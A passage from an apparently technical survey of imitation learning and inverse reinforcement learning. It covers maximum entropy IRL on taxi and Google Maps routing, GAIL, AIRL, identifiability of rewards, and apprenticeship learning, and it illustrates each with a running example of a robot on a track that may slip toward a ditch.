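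Listing every trajectory would take too long, so the algorithm makes two passes over the map. The first pass works back from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish from each state, which gives the probability of each action there. The second works forward from the start to calculate how often the policy visits each state. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

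The backward pass computes action probabilities for every state from which the destination can be reached, including states the expert never visited. A road that no recorded driver used still gets a reward from its features. If no recorded driver encountered some feature, such as a toll, the expert's total for that feature is zero while the model's is positive, so the feature's weight falls until training ends or a limit on the weights stops it. Abbeel and Ng's projection version would give the toll no weight unless one of its own policies had incurred it. The maximum entropy model penalises the toll most when a toll road would have suited the recorded trips, because those are the trips on which it gave toll roads the highest probability.

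### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between segments as actions. The reward depended on 22 features, which measured the miles driven on each type of road and counted the turns of each kind. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on about 1,850 trips and tested on 7,403 others. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

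| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action probabilities, better variant | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, looks for a reward under which the recorded routes score higher than every alternative by a clear margin. It works badly when drivers are inconsistent. A model that assigns probabilities action by action can give routes with equal reward different probabilities where roads branch, and Neu and Szepesvári's policies have the same form.

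The improvement over the action-by-action model is statistically significant but only one or two percentage points. All three learned models beat the fastest-route prediction by a larger margin, so drivers' choices reveal preferences beyond travel time. A learner that already has the map can usefully estimate those preferences from fewer than 2,000 trips. Each model predicted complete trips by competent drivers, so the test didn't examine what happens after a mistake.

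### Google Maps

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. *Discovering Cyclists' Visual Preferences Through Shared Bike Trajectories and Street View Images* (2024) adapts this method to study which streetscapes cyclists prefer. In the largest application, Barnes and colleagues trained rewards on 110 million recorded trips over a road network with 200 million states (*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, 2023).

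They learn a reward because a policy for route finding would have to give an action for every combination of location and destination, here about 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs. A reward needs only one number for each permitted move from one road segment to the next. Google can calculate those numbers in advance, store them, and run a fast search whenever someone asks for directions. If a driver misses a turn, the same search can start from the new position, so nobody has to demonstrate that recovery. This is possible because the planner has a map of where each turn leads.

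Barnes and colleagues also combined several older methods in an algorithm called RHIP. For a set number of steps from the recorded route, it considers all the ways to continue, as in the maximum entropy method. Beyond that, it assumes the driver takes the single best path, which takes much less computation. Ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 per cent faster than with the full maximum entropy method. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby options carefully and approximating the rest.

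With the learned reward, 49.6 per cent of predicted driving routes worldwide exactly matched the route driven, up from 42.8 per cent with hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. The relative gain for mopeds and scooters was 24.1 per cent, but that figure comes from nine metropolitan areas. RHIP contributed little to accuracy, beating the next-best inverse method by only 0.4 per cent for driving and 0.2 per cent for two-wheelers. The recorded routes come from people using the app's navigation, who presumably often followed its suggestions, so these routes aren't independent evidence of which routes people prefer.

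Much of the improvement came from giving every road segment its own adjustable number, in addition to a neural network that scores segments by their features. In the nine areas, exact matches for driving rose from 42.7 per cent with hand-tuned penalties to 46.3 per cent with the network and 50.3 per cent with both. These 360 million numbers can correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, and the learned reward cancelled the penalty. This correction does not carry over to other gated roads. On roads that neither the recorded drivers nor the model's own routes use, the system relies on the network and the hand-tuned penalties from which training started. Rewards trained in one region also did worse in others, apparently because preferences are partly local.

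*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews research on routes and daily activities up to August 2026. It finds strong evidence for planning over large networks, but limited evidence for transfer between networks and for predicting responses to real changes, such as a new toll. A driver who avoids a toll road may dislike paying, have a deadline, or lack information about the road. A flexible reward can fit any of these explanations, which predict the same routes today but different ones after the toll changes.

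### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Replanning whenever the reward changes is manageable on a map, but for a robot with many joints and unknown dynamics, each update can require a full run of reinforcement learning. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a learner should compute a reward at all if the aim is to act like the expert.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" begins by showing that inferring a reward with a later form of the maximum entropy method, then optimising it, is equivalent to searching directly for a policy whose occupancy is close to the expert's. If the reward can be any function of state and action, the match is exact. The reward then penalises the learner for visiting a state and action more often than the expert does.

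Matching the expert's recorded occupancy of states and actions exactly is the wrong goal when the recordings are finite. In a large environment, most pairs of state and action never appear in the recordings. A learner that matched the recordings exactly could never visit those pairs, even if the expert would have done so in other recordings. Abbeel and Ng avoid this by considering only rewards built from a short list of features, but the learner may then fail to imitate the expert if the features are poorly chosen.

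Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, uses a neural network called a *discriminator* in place of the list. Its output D(s, a), between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a pair of state and action came from the learner rather than the expert. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The learner practises with its current policy, and the program records the states and actions.
2. The discriminator takes a training step that raises D on the learner's data and lowers it on the expert's.
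3. The policy takes a small reinforcement learning step, with −log D(s, a) as its reward.

The discriminator tries to maximise, and the policy to minimise,

E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where each average is over the states and actions that the learner or the expert produces. With an ideal discriminator, minimising this brings the two occupancies together. The learner needs no model of the dynamics, because practice shows it where its actions lead.

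Suppose a van drifts to the edge of the road, which no demonstration covers. The discriminator can easily identify the learner there, so D is close to 1 and the reward is close to zero, whichever way the van steers. If the van gets back to the centre, D might fall to 0.5 and the reward rise to 0.69 per step. The learner can therefore learn by reinforcement that steering back leads to higher rewards later, provided the van happens to try it during practice. Ho and Ermon observe that their learner has to find such actions by random exploration, whereas DAgger can get them by querying the expert.

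"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" compares GAIL with behavioural cloning on nine simulated control tasks, using policies trained on the true reward as experts. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL nearly always reached at least 0.7 on the larger tasks, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest task, moving a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never got above 0.6. Cloning did well on several other tasks when it had enough data, and it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a task in which an arm moves to a target.

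Two apprenticeship methods with linear rewards received the same amount of practice as GAIL. On a four-legged robot called Ant, they did worse than random actions, which suggests that their features described the task poorly. The comparison with cloning is less even because the clone had no practice. GAIL removes the need to write a reward, but it needed about as much practice as training the experts from the true reward had taken, so it does little to reduce wear on the robot.

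### Why the discriminator is not a reusable reward

The discriminator's output depends on the learner as well as the expert. For a given pair of state and action, the ideal value is

D = learner's occupancy / (learner's occupancy + expert's occupancy)

Suppose the expert spends 10 per cent of its time driving straight ahead in the right lane. If the learner spends 30 per cent of its time doing so, D is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If the learner cuts this to 5 per cent, D is 0.33 and the reward is 1.10. The road and the expert's preferences haven't changed. The reward is higher only because the learner has gone from driving this way more often than the expert to driving this way less often.

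When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 for every state and action they visit, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. A second learner trained from scratch with this final discriminator would get the same reward of 0.69 for all of them, so it could not learn from the reward which were better. Elsewhere, the output depends on how the network extrapolates and on what it retains from earlier rounds of training, when the learner made different mistakes. An engineer who wants to use the reward on a robot with different dynamics therefore needs another method, such as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) says can recover rewards that are robust to such changes.

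A reward learned by the maximum entropy method is easier to reuse. The method also compares the expert with the learner, but it uses the comparison to set the reward's weights, and the final weights still give one road a higher reward than another when the learner matches the expert.

### What the learner matches, and in whose states

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) puts cloning, expert queries and reward matching into one framework. In each case, the learner tries to match the expert's average values, or *moments*, of certain functions of behaviour. An imagined opponent picks the function whose average differs most between the two, and the learner changes its policy to reduce the difference. The methods differ in the functions the opponent can choose and in whether the comparison uses the expert's states or the learner's.

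In the table, H is the horizon, u is recoverability, as in DAgger's guarantee, and ε is the average mismatch per step after training, with the functions scaled to a common range. The bounds leave out constant factors.

| What the learner matches | States used | Examples | Needs | Greatest loss compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run values of actions | The expert's | Behavioural cloning | Recordings only | εH² |
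| Long-run values of actions, if the expert continues | The learner's | DAgger | Practice and an expert to ask | εuH |
| Rewards at each step | Both, from complete runs | Abbeel and Ng, maximum entropy, GAIL | Recordings and practice, or known dynamics | εH |

The factors of H come from the size of the functions. A single action can change the long-run value by as much as H, because it can lower the reward at every later step. A mismatch of ε on this scale can therefore mean a loss of εH at each of H steps, or εH² in total. If the expert takes over after the action, the value changes by at most u, which gives εuH. The reward at one step has a fixed range, so a mismatch of ε per step adds up to only εH.

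In the fork-in-the-road example, a clone that took the wrong road on one 100-step drive in ten had an average error of only 0.001 in the expert's states, but an expected cost of 10. When the learner drives for itself, it spends a tenth of its time on a road the expert never uses, so a reward that penalises this road reveals a mismatch of 0.1 per step. To reduce the mismatch to 0.001, the learner can take the wrong road on only one drive in a thousand, which lowers the expected cost to 0.1.

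Reward matching avoids the quadratic term because its measure of error already includes the consequences of each mistake, but it cannot make those mistakes reversible. Swamy and colleagues point out that where mistakes are irreversible, a learner that errs at a constant rate κ can still lose an amount of order κH², whatever feedback it gets. To keep the loss proportional to H, its error rate has to shrink as the task gets longer. If the learner can recover quickly, u is small and DAgger's bound is about as good as the one for reward matching.

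A method can infer a reward and still lack the linear bound. Neu and Szepesvári's method infers one, but its loss compares actions in the expert's states, so on this classification it belongs with cloning. Its advantage over a clone must come from the planner's knowledge of the dynamics. Like Ross and Bagnell's, the bounds also take ε as given and don't show how many demonstrations each method needs to reach it. Foster and colleagues' later result for cloning is stated in terms of the number of demonstrations, and it has no quadratic term when one rule covers every step and the learner can represent that rule.

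On two simulated robot tasks, Swamy and colleagues found that cloning could match the expert with enough data, which suggests little covariate shift. On one of the tasks, HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, their reward-matching algorithm learned a strong policy from far fewer demonstrations than cloning needed.

Reward matching has the stronger guarantee but requires a harder search. Swamy and colleagues describe a task shaped like a tree, where every action leads to a new state and no two paths rejoin. With five actions and ten steps, a method that compares actions in given states has 50 options to consider, five at each step, while reward matching has to consider nearly ten million complete paths. A planner with a road map can find the best route without listing them all, because many routes share the same segments, but a learner without a map has to find good paths through practice.

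## What demonstrations leave open about states the expert never reached

Researchers often prefer an inferred reward to a copied policy because they expect the reward to apply in states the recordings don't cover. Ng and Russell (2000) called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Arora and Doshi likewise expect a learned reward to remain useful when the learner's environment has additional states. How useful it is in those states depends on what else the learner knows.

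### A robot on a track

Suppose a robot drives along a track. At every step on the track it has a 1 per cent chance of slipping to the edge, whichever action it chooses. At the edge, "steer back" returns it to the track, and "straight" puts it in a ditch, where it stays for good. The expert always steers back.

A 50-step demonstration has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no slip. A copier trained only on a demonstration without a slip has no example of what to do at the edge. If it tosses a coin each time it gets there, it ends up in the ditch within 100 steps in about 39 per cent of runs. More demonstrations would soon fill this gap, since the chance that ten of them all miss the edge is below 1 per cent. But they wouldn't help if the expert, like ALVINN's driver, never strayed.

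An apprentice has the same recording but also knows the dynamics. Its features are the time spent on the track, at the edge and in the ditch. With a discount of 0.9, the recorded expert's totals are about (10, 0, 0), while a policy that goes straight at the edge averages (9.17, 0.08, 0.74). If Abbeel and Ng's projection version starts from that policy, its reward weights are the expert's totals minus the policy's, or (0.83, −0.08, −0.74). Under these weights, the best plan at the edge is to steer back, so the robot never enters the ditch.

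The recording alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because an expert who liked ditches would have left the same recording in a run without a slip. The apprentice steers back because the algorithm gives a negative weight to any state that the learner visits and the recorded expert doesn't, which happens to be a good guess in this case.

### What the planner needs to know

Suppose the apprentice has not learned what the two actions do at the edge. Even if its reward is exactly right, with the track good and the ditch bad, it can only guess which action to take, and it ends up in the ditch as often as the copier. It could learn where the actions lead through practice, but some of the practice runs would end in the ditch.

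Suppose the apprentice knows the dynamics of a training simulator in which the robot never slips. Every run from the start stays on the track, so a policy that would steer back at the edge has the same totals as one that would go straight, and both match the expert perfectly. The algorithm can therefore stop with whichever policy it tried first. If that policy goes straight, it ends up in the ditch within 100 steps in about 63 per cent of runs on the real track, where the robot does slip, which is worse than tossing a coin each time. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds in the simulator, because it concerns totals from the usual starting states.

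Finally, suppose the apprentice trains with slips and has an accurate model of the dynamics, and can return to the track in one step over either grass or flowers. The expert's recordings show neither route, so they are consistent with any difference in reward between the two. The projection version will usually assign grass and flowers different weights, but only because the learner's earlier policies happened to cross one more often than the other. The planner can find both routes, but without other evidence it has no basis for choosing the one the expert would prefer. If the expert once swerved around a flower bed in the middle of the track, and the designer had included a feature for flowers, the planner could apply that preference at the edge.

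### Which rewards fit the expert's behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a known policy optimal when the reward depends only on the state. As The Gradient writes it, the condition is that for every alternative action a,

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ⪰ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P₁ contains the probabilities of each next state under the expert's action, P_a contains them under the alternative, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of values V, the discounted total reward the expert collects from each state onwards. The symbol ⪰ means that no entry on the left is negative, so the expert's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive this by comparing two actions in the same state. The present reward is the same for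 both, so it cancels and only the value of the next states differs.

On the track, both actions have the same effect, and nothing the robot does in the ditch matters. The only real constraint comes from the edge, where the track must be worth at least as much as the ditch:

9.91 r_track + 0.09 r_edge ≥ 10 r_ditch

Reversing the signs of any reward that breaks this inequality gives a reward that satisfies it, so half of all possible rewards fit an expert who steers back. If the recordings don't include the edge, even this constraint is lost, and a reward that favours the ditch fits as well as any other.

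The all-zero reward always satisfies the condition too. Ng and Russell called the existence of so many solutions *degeneracy*. They proposed choosing the reward that separates the expert's policy from its alternatives as widely as possible, with a limit on the size of the rewards and a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the gap is widest when the track gets 1, the ditch −1 and the edge 1. The edge gets a high reward because an expert who keeps returning to the track sometimes slips to the edge again. A small penalty on the size of the rewards brings the edge down to 0. Both sets of rewards are consistent with the expert's driving, and the choice between them depends entirely on the penalty.

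### Rewards that agree until the dynamics change

Even complete knowledge of the expert's policy leaves a large family of rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can replace a reward r with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. Here s is the present state, s′ is the next one, and Φ, the *potential*, is any number attached to each state. This change is called *reward shaping*. Along a trajectory, the bonus for entering each state cancels the charge for leaving it. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so no policy can alter it. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other kind of change is safe in every environment.

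Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices encountered the same problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the result that behaviour determines a reward only up to such a potential.

Shaping does no harm while the dynamics stay the same, but *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains how it can fail when they change. Suppose the expert's true reward is 1 for every step on the track. If the potential is the value of each state, the shaped reward is 0 for steering back at the edge, −8.9 for going straight there, and 0 on average for everything else. This fits the expert's driving perfectly. Now suppose an engineer installs the shaped reward in a robot with reversed controls, so that "straight" returns it to the track and "steer back" puts it in the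 ditch. The shaped reward for "straight" is still −8.9, so the planner chooses "steer back", whereas with the true reward it would have chosen "straight".

The shaped reward is little more than a list of the expert's actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. For any set of policies, if the possible rewards are the logarithms of the probabilities those policies give to each action, then inferring a reward by a standard maximum entropy method is equivalent to behavioural cloning over those policies. In a state the expert never reached, the clone's arbitrary preference between actions becomes an arbitrary reward. An inferred reward can improve on cloning only if the designer restricts the possible rewards in some other way, for example to a few features that also apply in new states.

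### Rewards that depend only on the state

One such restriction is to let the reward depend on where the robot is but not on what it does. Such a reward can encode that the track is a good place to be, but not that "steer back" is the right action, so it remains correct when someone rewires the controls.

Fu and colleagues built this restriction into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL. AIRL uses a discriminator, as GAIL does, but one with a special form:

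D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, and π(a | s) is the learner's probability of choosing that action, which the program already has. When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, so it still differs between good and bad actions. The term h in f can absorb any shaping, and the engineer keeps the term g as the reward.

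In theory, g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment links its states closely enough through shared predecessors. The first condition rules out the random slips. The proof also assumes that the learner has matched the expert's preferences in every state, so it doesn't cover an edge that no recording shows. The expert on the track never chooses whether to visit the edge, so we can't tell from its driving how much it minds being there. Subtracting 1 from the edge's reward and adding 0.009 to the track's would leave every steering choice unchanged, but it would matter to someone deciding how much to spend on better tyres.

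Fu and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards still worked after the dynamics changed. In one test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and they then moved the walls to block the old route. New policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently found the goal, while rewards that also depended on actions led the learner back along the blocked route. In another test, the expert was a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, reused without further training, scored −59, and none of the alternative methods moved the robot forwards.

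Restricting the reward to states hurts performance when the expert's reward also depends on actions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored about 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions, slightly more than the expert's 1,811. The state-only version scored 892, probably because the true reward in this task also penalizes effort.

### Rewards that peak at the demonstrations

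A reward that still works when the dynamics change may give little guidance in states the expert never reached. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained several maximum entropy methods, including AIRL with a state-only reward, on four short demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a square. The demonstrations came from four directions and formed an X. AIRL's reward was high along the X and low almost everywhere else, so a learner starting between the arms had little to guide it towards the centre.

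Maximum entropy methods raise the reward of the expert's trajectories relative to the learner's. If a neural network can give every location its own reward, the easiest way to do this is to reward the places the expert visited. Unlike hand-chosen features, such a network doesn't connect similar places.

BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces, as Neu and Szepesvári's method does, but it uses practice in place of a planner:

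1. The learner practises and takes a reinforcement learning step towards a higher score under the current reward.
2. The program measures the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's in the recorded states.
3. It calculates how a change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and adjusts the reward to reduce this difference.
4. It repeats these steps.

Like cloning, the second step uses only the expert's states. But the reward has to guide the learner through every state it explores during practice, so a reward that is flat away from the demonstrations works badly. On the X-shaped task, BC-IRL learned a reward that fell steadily with distance from the centre in every direction.

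Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points that didn't overlap with the original ones. With BC-IRL's reward, the final squared distance from the goal averaged 0.04, compared with 0.36 for exact maximum entropy and 0.53 for AIRL, though the results varied widely across only three training runs. When they trained AIRL's new policy for three times as long, its average fell to 0.08. AIRL's reward did peak at the goal, where the four demonstrations met, but the learner took a long time to find it. A planner that knew the dynamics could have found the same peak without any training.

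In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point in space. The researchers gave 100 demonstrations with targets inside a cube 0.2 metres wide, then tested the arm on targets from larger cubes. The table shows how often the arm reached the target.

| What the researchers carried over | 0.25 m cube | 0.4 m cube | 0.55 m cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL's reward, with new training | 100% | 100% | 76% |
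| AIRL's reward, with new training | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL's policy, unchanged | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL's policy, unchanged | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Clone | 86% | 56% | 35% |
| GAIL's policy | 88% | 58% | 37% |

The comparison favours the rewards over the policies, because only the new policies could practise on the new targets. But extra practice doesn't explain the last column, since AIRL's learner also had it there and did no better than the clone. The middle column supports inferring a reward more strongly, because both rewards led to far more successes than any unchanged policy.

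AIRL did well when Fu and colleagues changed the walls or the robot's legs, but badly when Szot and colleagues moved the targets far away. In the first case, the learner had probably explored much of the relevant space during training. Making the reward depend only on state removes the old dynamics from it, but provides no information about how good the new places are. In the track example, such a reward might be high on the recorded stretch and equally low on the grass, on the flowers and in the ditch. A planner would still return to the track, since it is one step away, but nothing in the reward would make it avoid the flowers.

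### Several experts and several environments

Recordings from several environments can rule out rewards that recordings from a single environment can't. An expert driving the robot with reversed controls would choose "straight" at the edge. That choice contradicts the shaped reward that penalised "straight" by 8.9, but not the simple reward of 1 per step on the track.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact for experts who vary their actions but favour better ones. Such an expert maximises the reward plus λ times the *entropy* of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. If its policy is π, the reward must have the form

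r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where E is an average over the next states that action a leads to. The function v can be anything, so one expert's complete policy leaves one free number for every state. A second expert with the same reward in another environment gives a second formula for r, and the two must agree. Cao and colleagues proved that this fixes the reward up to a constant if the environments are different enough. Two experts in the same environment can sometimes suffice if one values the future more than the other.

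*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate what counts as "different enough". Two experts leave two unknown numbers for each state, and each state-action pair gives one equation relating them. With |S| states, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when 2|S| − 1 of these equations are independent. This is one fewer than the number of unknowns because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the experts' behaviour.

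If the experts share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the test is simpler. It uses a table in which each row is the difference between the next-state probabilities under two actions in the same state. The table must have |S| − 1 independent rows. The track has three states, so it needs two independent rows, but it has only one because its actions differ only at the edge. Watching a patient driver and an impatient one therefore wouldn't be enough.

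Rolland and colleagues also proved that some rewards cannot be identified however many experts are observed. This happens whenever part of the state changes independently of anyone's actions. Suppose it sometimes rains on the track. An expert who hates rain and one who enjoys it drive the same way, provided the rain changes each expert's reward by the same amount whatever that expert does. The difference would matter only if a later robot could choose to drive under a roof.

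These results assume that the learner knows each expert's action probabilities in every state. The results remove ambiguity about why the expert acts as it does, but someone still has to record what it does in states missing from the demonstrations.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. An environment, in their sense, includes the starting state as well as the dynamics. A robotics laboratory can often change an object's position, weight or friction cheaply, while each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Their method assumes known dynamics and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and works as follows:

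1. Collect demonstrations from every available environment in turn until there is a rough estimate of the weights.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the expert's best behaviour there depends on the combinations of weights that are still uncertain.
3. Ask for demonstrations in the environment where this dependence is strongest.
4. Estimate the weights again and return to step 2.

On the track, step 2 would favour starting the robot at the edge, because a demonstration that starts there begins with the choice between grass and flowers. An ordinary demonstration passes through the edge less than once on average in 50 steps.

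Once the initial estimate is good enough, the largest loss from using the learned reward in any available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, although getting the initial estimate takes longer when there are more. In experiments, the method needed as little as one-fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives to learn equally transferable rewards. Outside the available environments, some error may remain however many demonstrations the expert gives. For example, if no available environment contains flowers, the learner can't find out how the expert values them.

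### Acting on an unknown reward

A learner may not need the exact reward if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same action. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward consistent with two experts produces an optimal policy in a third environment, even though the reward remains uncertain.

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) describes a case where agreement with the expert's actions extends to some unseen states. In these control problems, the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, and the objective penalizes the squares of errors and effort. Any objective that reproduces the expert's actions in the recorded states also reproduces them everywhere on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface passing through those states. Away from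 that surface, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it.

For example, recordings of a van 10 and 20 centimetres left of centre, and otherwise in the same condition, would determine the right steering for a van a metre to the right. But in problems of this form the expert's action is a linear function of the state plus a constant, so a clone restricted to such functions would extrapolate equally well along the line through those two states. The accuracy comes from knowing the mathematical form of the problem, and the extrapolation would fail if there were a ditch half a metre from the centre.

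The rewards that fit the demonstrations usually disagree somewhere. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways of handling this. Many methods pick one reward that fits, which works if it is close to the true one. Others plan for the least favourable reward, which can be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli average over the rewards that fit.

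The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli proved that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any recordings. They instead use a set of rewards with limits on the values that the rewards produce, so that every deterministic policy is equally likely at the start. In a recorded state, the average of the rewards that fit the expert, called the *centroid*, gives 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action. In an unrecorded state, their algorithm gives every action 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions.

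If the recordings don't include the edge, both actions there earn 0.5, and so does every action in the ditch. Given the dynamics and a discount of 0.9, the planner calculates a total of about 9.5 for steering back and 5 for going straight. It steers back because the expert's actions on the track earn more than any action in places the recordings don't cover. It scores grass and flowers equally, so it would drive over the flowers if that route were one step shorter.

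In the original environment, the best plan for the exact centroid is also optimal for the true reward if the assumptions about the expert are correct. In other environments, the centroid mainly rewards the learner for returning to recorded states and repeating the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli saw this in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, where the new environment reversed the direction of every arrow action. Averaging gives the learner a clear rule for unfamiliar states, but it adds no information about the expert's preferences beyond what the recordings contain.

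### A teacher who chooses what to show

An expert who knows that a robot is learning can deliberately visit informative states. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but at first only the person knows what it is. The person's actions therefore earn some reward directly and also give the robot information it can use to earn more later.

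In such a game, the person's best behaviour may differ from what would be best if they acted alone. Suppose the expert on the track can also drive to the edge on purpose. A driver who cares only about staying on the track would never do so, but a teacher might do it once and return over the grass, giving up a step or two on the track. If the robot would otherwise toss a coin at the edge, this demonstration shows it which way back to take and removes its 39 per cent chance of ending up in the ditch within 100 steps.

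The robot has to interpret the lesson correctly. Most of the methods above assume that the expert is trying to collect as much reward as possible during the demonstration, so a robot using them may conclude from a teacher's detour to the edge that the edge itself is rewarding. In the cooperative game, the robot considers that the person may be teaching, so it can treat the detour as information about how to recover. The person and the robot each need a reasonably accurate idea of how the other will behave.

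The teacher also has to know which situations the robot is likely to meet. Someone who expects the robot to slip on only one side of the track may demonstrate a perfect recovery there and none on the other side.

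## Whether practice in the environment teaches recovery

A robot that practises gets into situations by itself and sees where its actions lead, so a teacher doesn't have to guess which situations it will encounter. Practice takes none of the expert's time, but some practice runs end in a crash, and harder tasks can require an enormous number of attempts.

### Learning the dynamics from failed attempts

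The original form of apprenticeship learning needs a model of the dynamics. A learner without one could use E³, a reinforcement learning algorithm that deliberately visits states its model describes badly until the model is accurate enough. On a helicopter, some of those states are crashes. Abbeel and Ng (2005) report in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that their first crash happened during manual exploration. A human pilot was moving the sticks through their extreme ranges to test the helicopter's limits when the rotor head came apart in mid-air.

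They proved that a learner with demonstrations can do without deliberate exploration. Their procedure is:

1. The teacher performs the task a number of times, and the learner records the states, the actions and the total reward.
2. The learner fits a model of the dynamics to all the trajectories recorded so far.
3. A planner finds a policy that is close to the best one for this model.
4. The learner tries the policy several times in the real environment. If it earns about as much as the teacher did, the procedure stops. Otherwise the learner adds the new trajectories to its data and returns to step 2.

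Suppose the policy from step 3 does much worse than the teacher in reality. The model is accurate in the states the teacher often visits, so it gives roughly the right value for the teacher's policy. The planner could have chosen that policy, so the one it did choose must have at least as high a value in the model. The model therefore overestimates the chosen policy, which can happen only if that policy quite often reaches states and actions where the model is wrong. The failed trial adds data about those states and actions. The model needs only a limited number of visits to each before it is accurate there, so the number of failures is also limited.

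The step from "the model overestimated the policy" to "the policy reached badly modelled states" rests on a result called the simulation lemma. Take a set of states and actions where the model's next-state probabilities are within ε of the true ones, and suppose the policy stays inside this set for a whole run with probability at least 1 − η. The model's estimate of the total reward is then wrong by at most

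H²εR_max + ηHR_max

where R_max is the largest reward for one step. For a 50-step run with rewards of up to 1, an ε of 0.001 and an η of 0.01 give an error of at most 3. A larger error means that the policy must have gone where the model is poor.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the reward. It also requires either a finite set of states or dynamics in which the next state is a linear function of the action and of known features of the present state, plus random noise. The teacher must supply enough demonstrations for the first model. The number needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the constants are huge. For the track, with three states, two actions, 50 steps, a tolerance of 5 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the formula gives about ten trillion demonstrations. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, however, because the proof requires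 only that the first model be accurate for at least one good policy.

The method teaches recovery from mistakes that are frequent enough to lower the average reward. Suppose that no demonstration on the track contains a slip and that the learner's reward penalizes the ditch. The learner's first model has no data about the edge, so its first policy does something arbitrary there. If the policy goes straight, some trials end in the ditch, the average reward falls below the teacher's, and the next model includes the ditch. But the procedure stops once the average is close enough to the teacher's, so if the robot slipped in only one run out of a thousand, a policy that goes straight at the edge would pass the test in step 4 and never improve.

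*Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post about this work, objects that step 3 builds an approximate policy on top of an approximate model. The concern is reasonable, because planning can favor actions that look good only because of errors in the model. Abbeel and Ng's procedure relies on the real trials to expose such errors.

### Helicopter aerobatics

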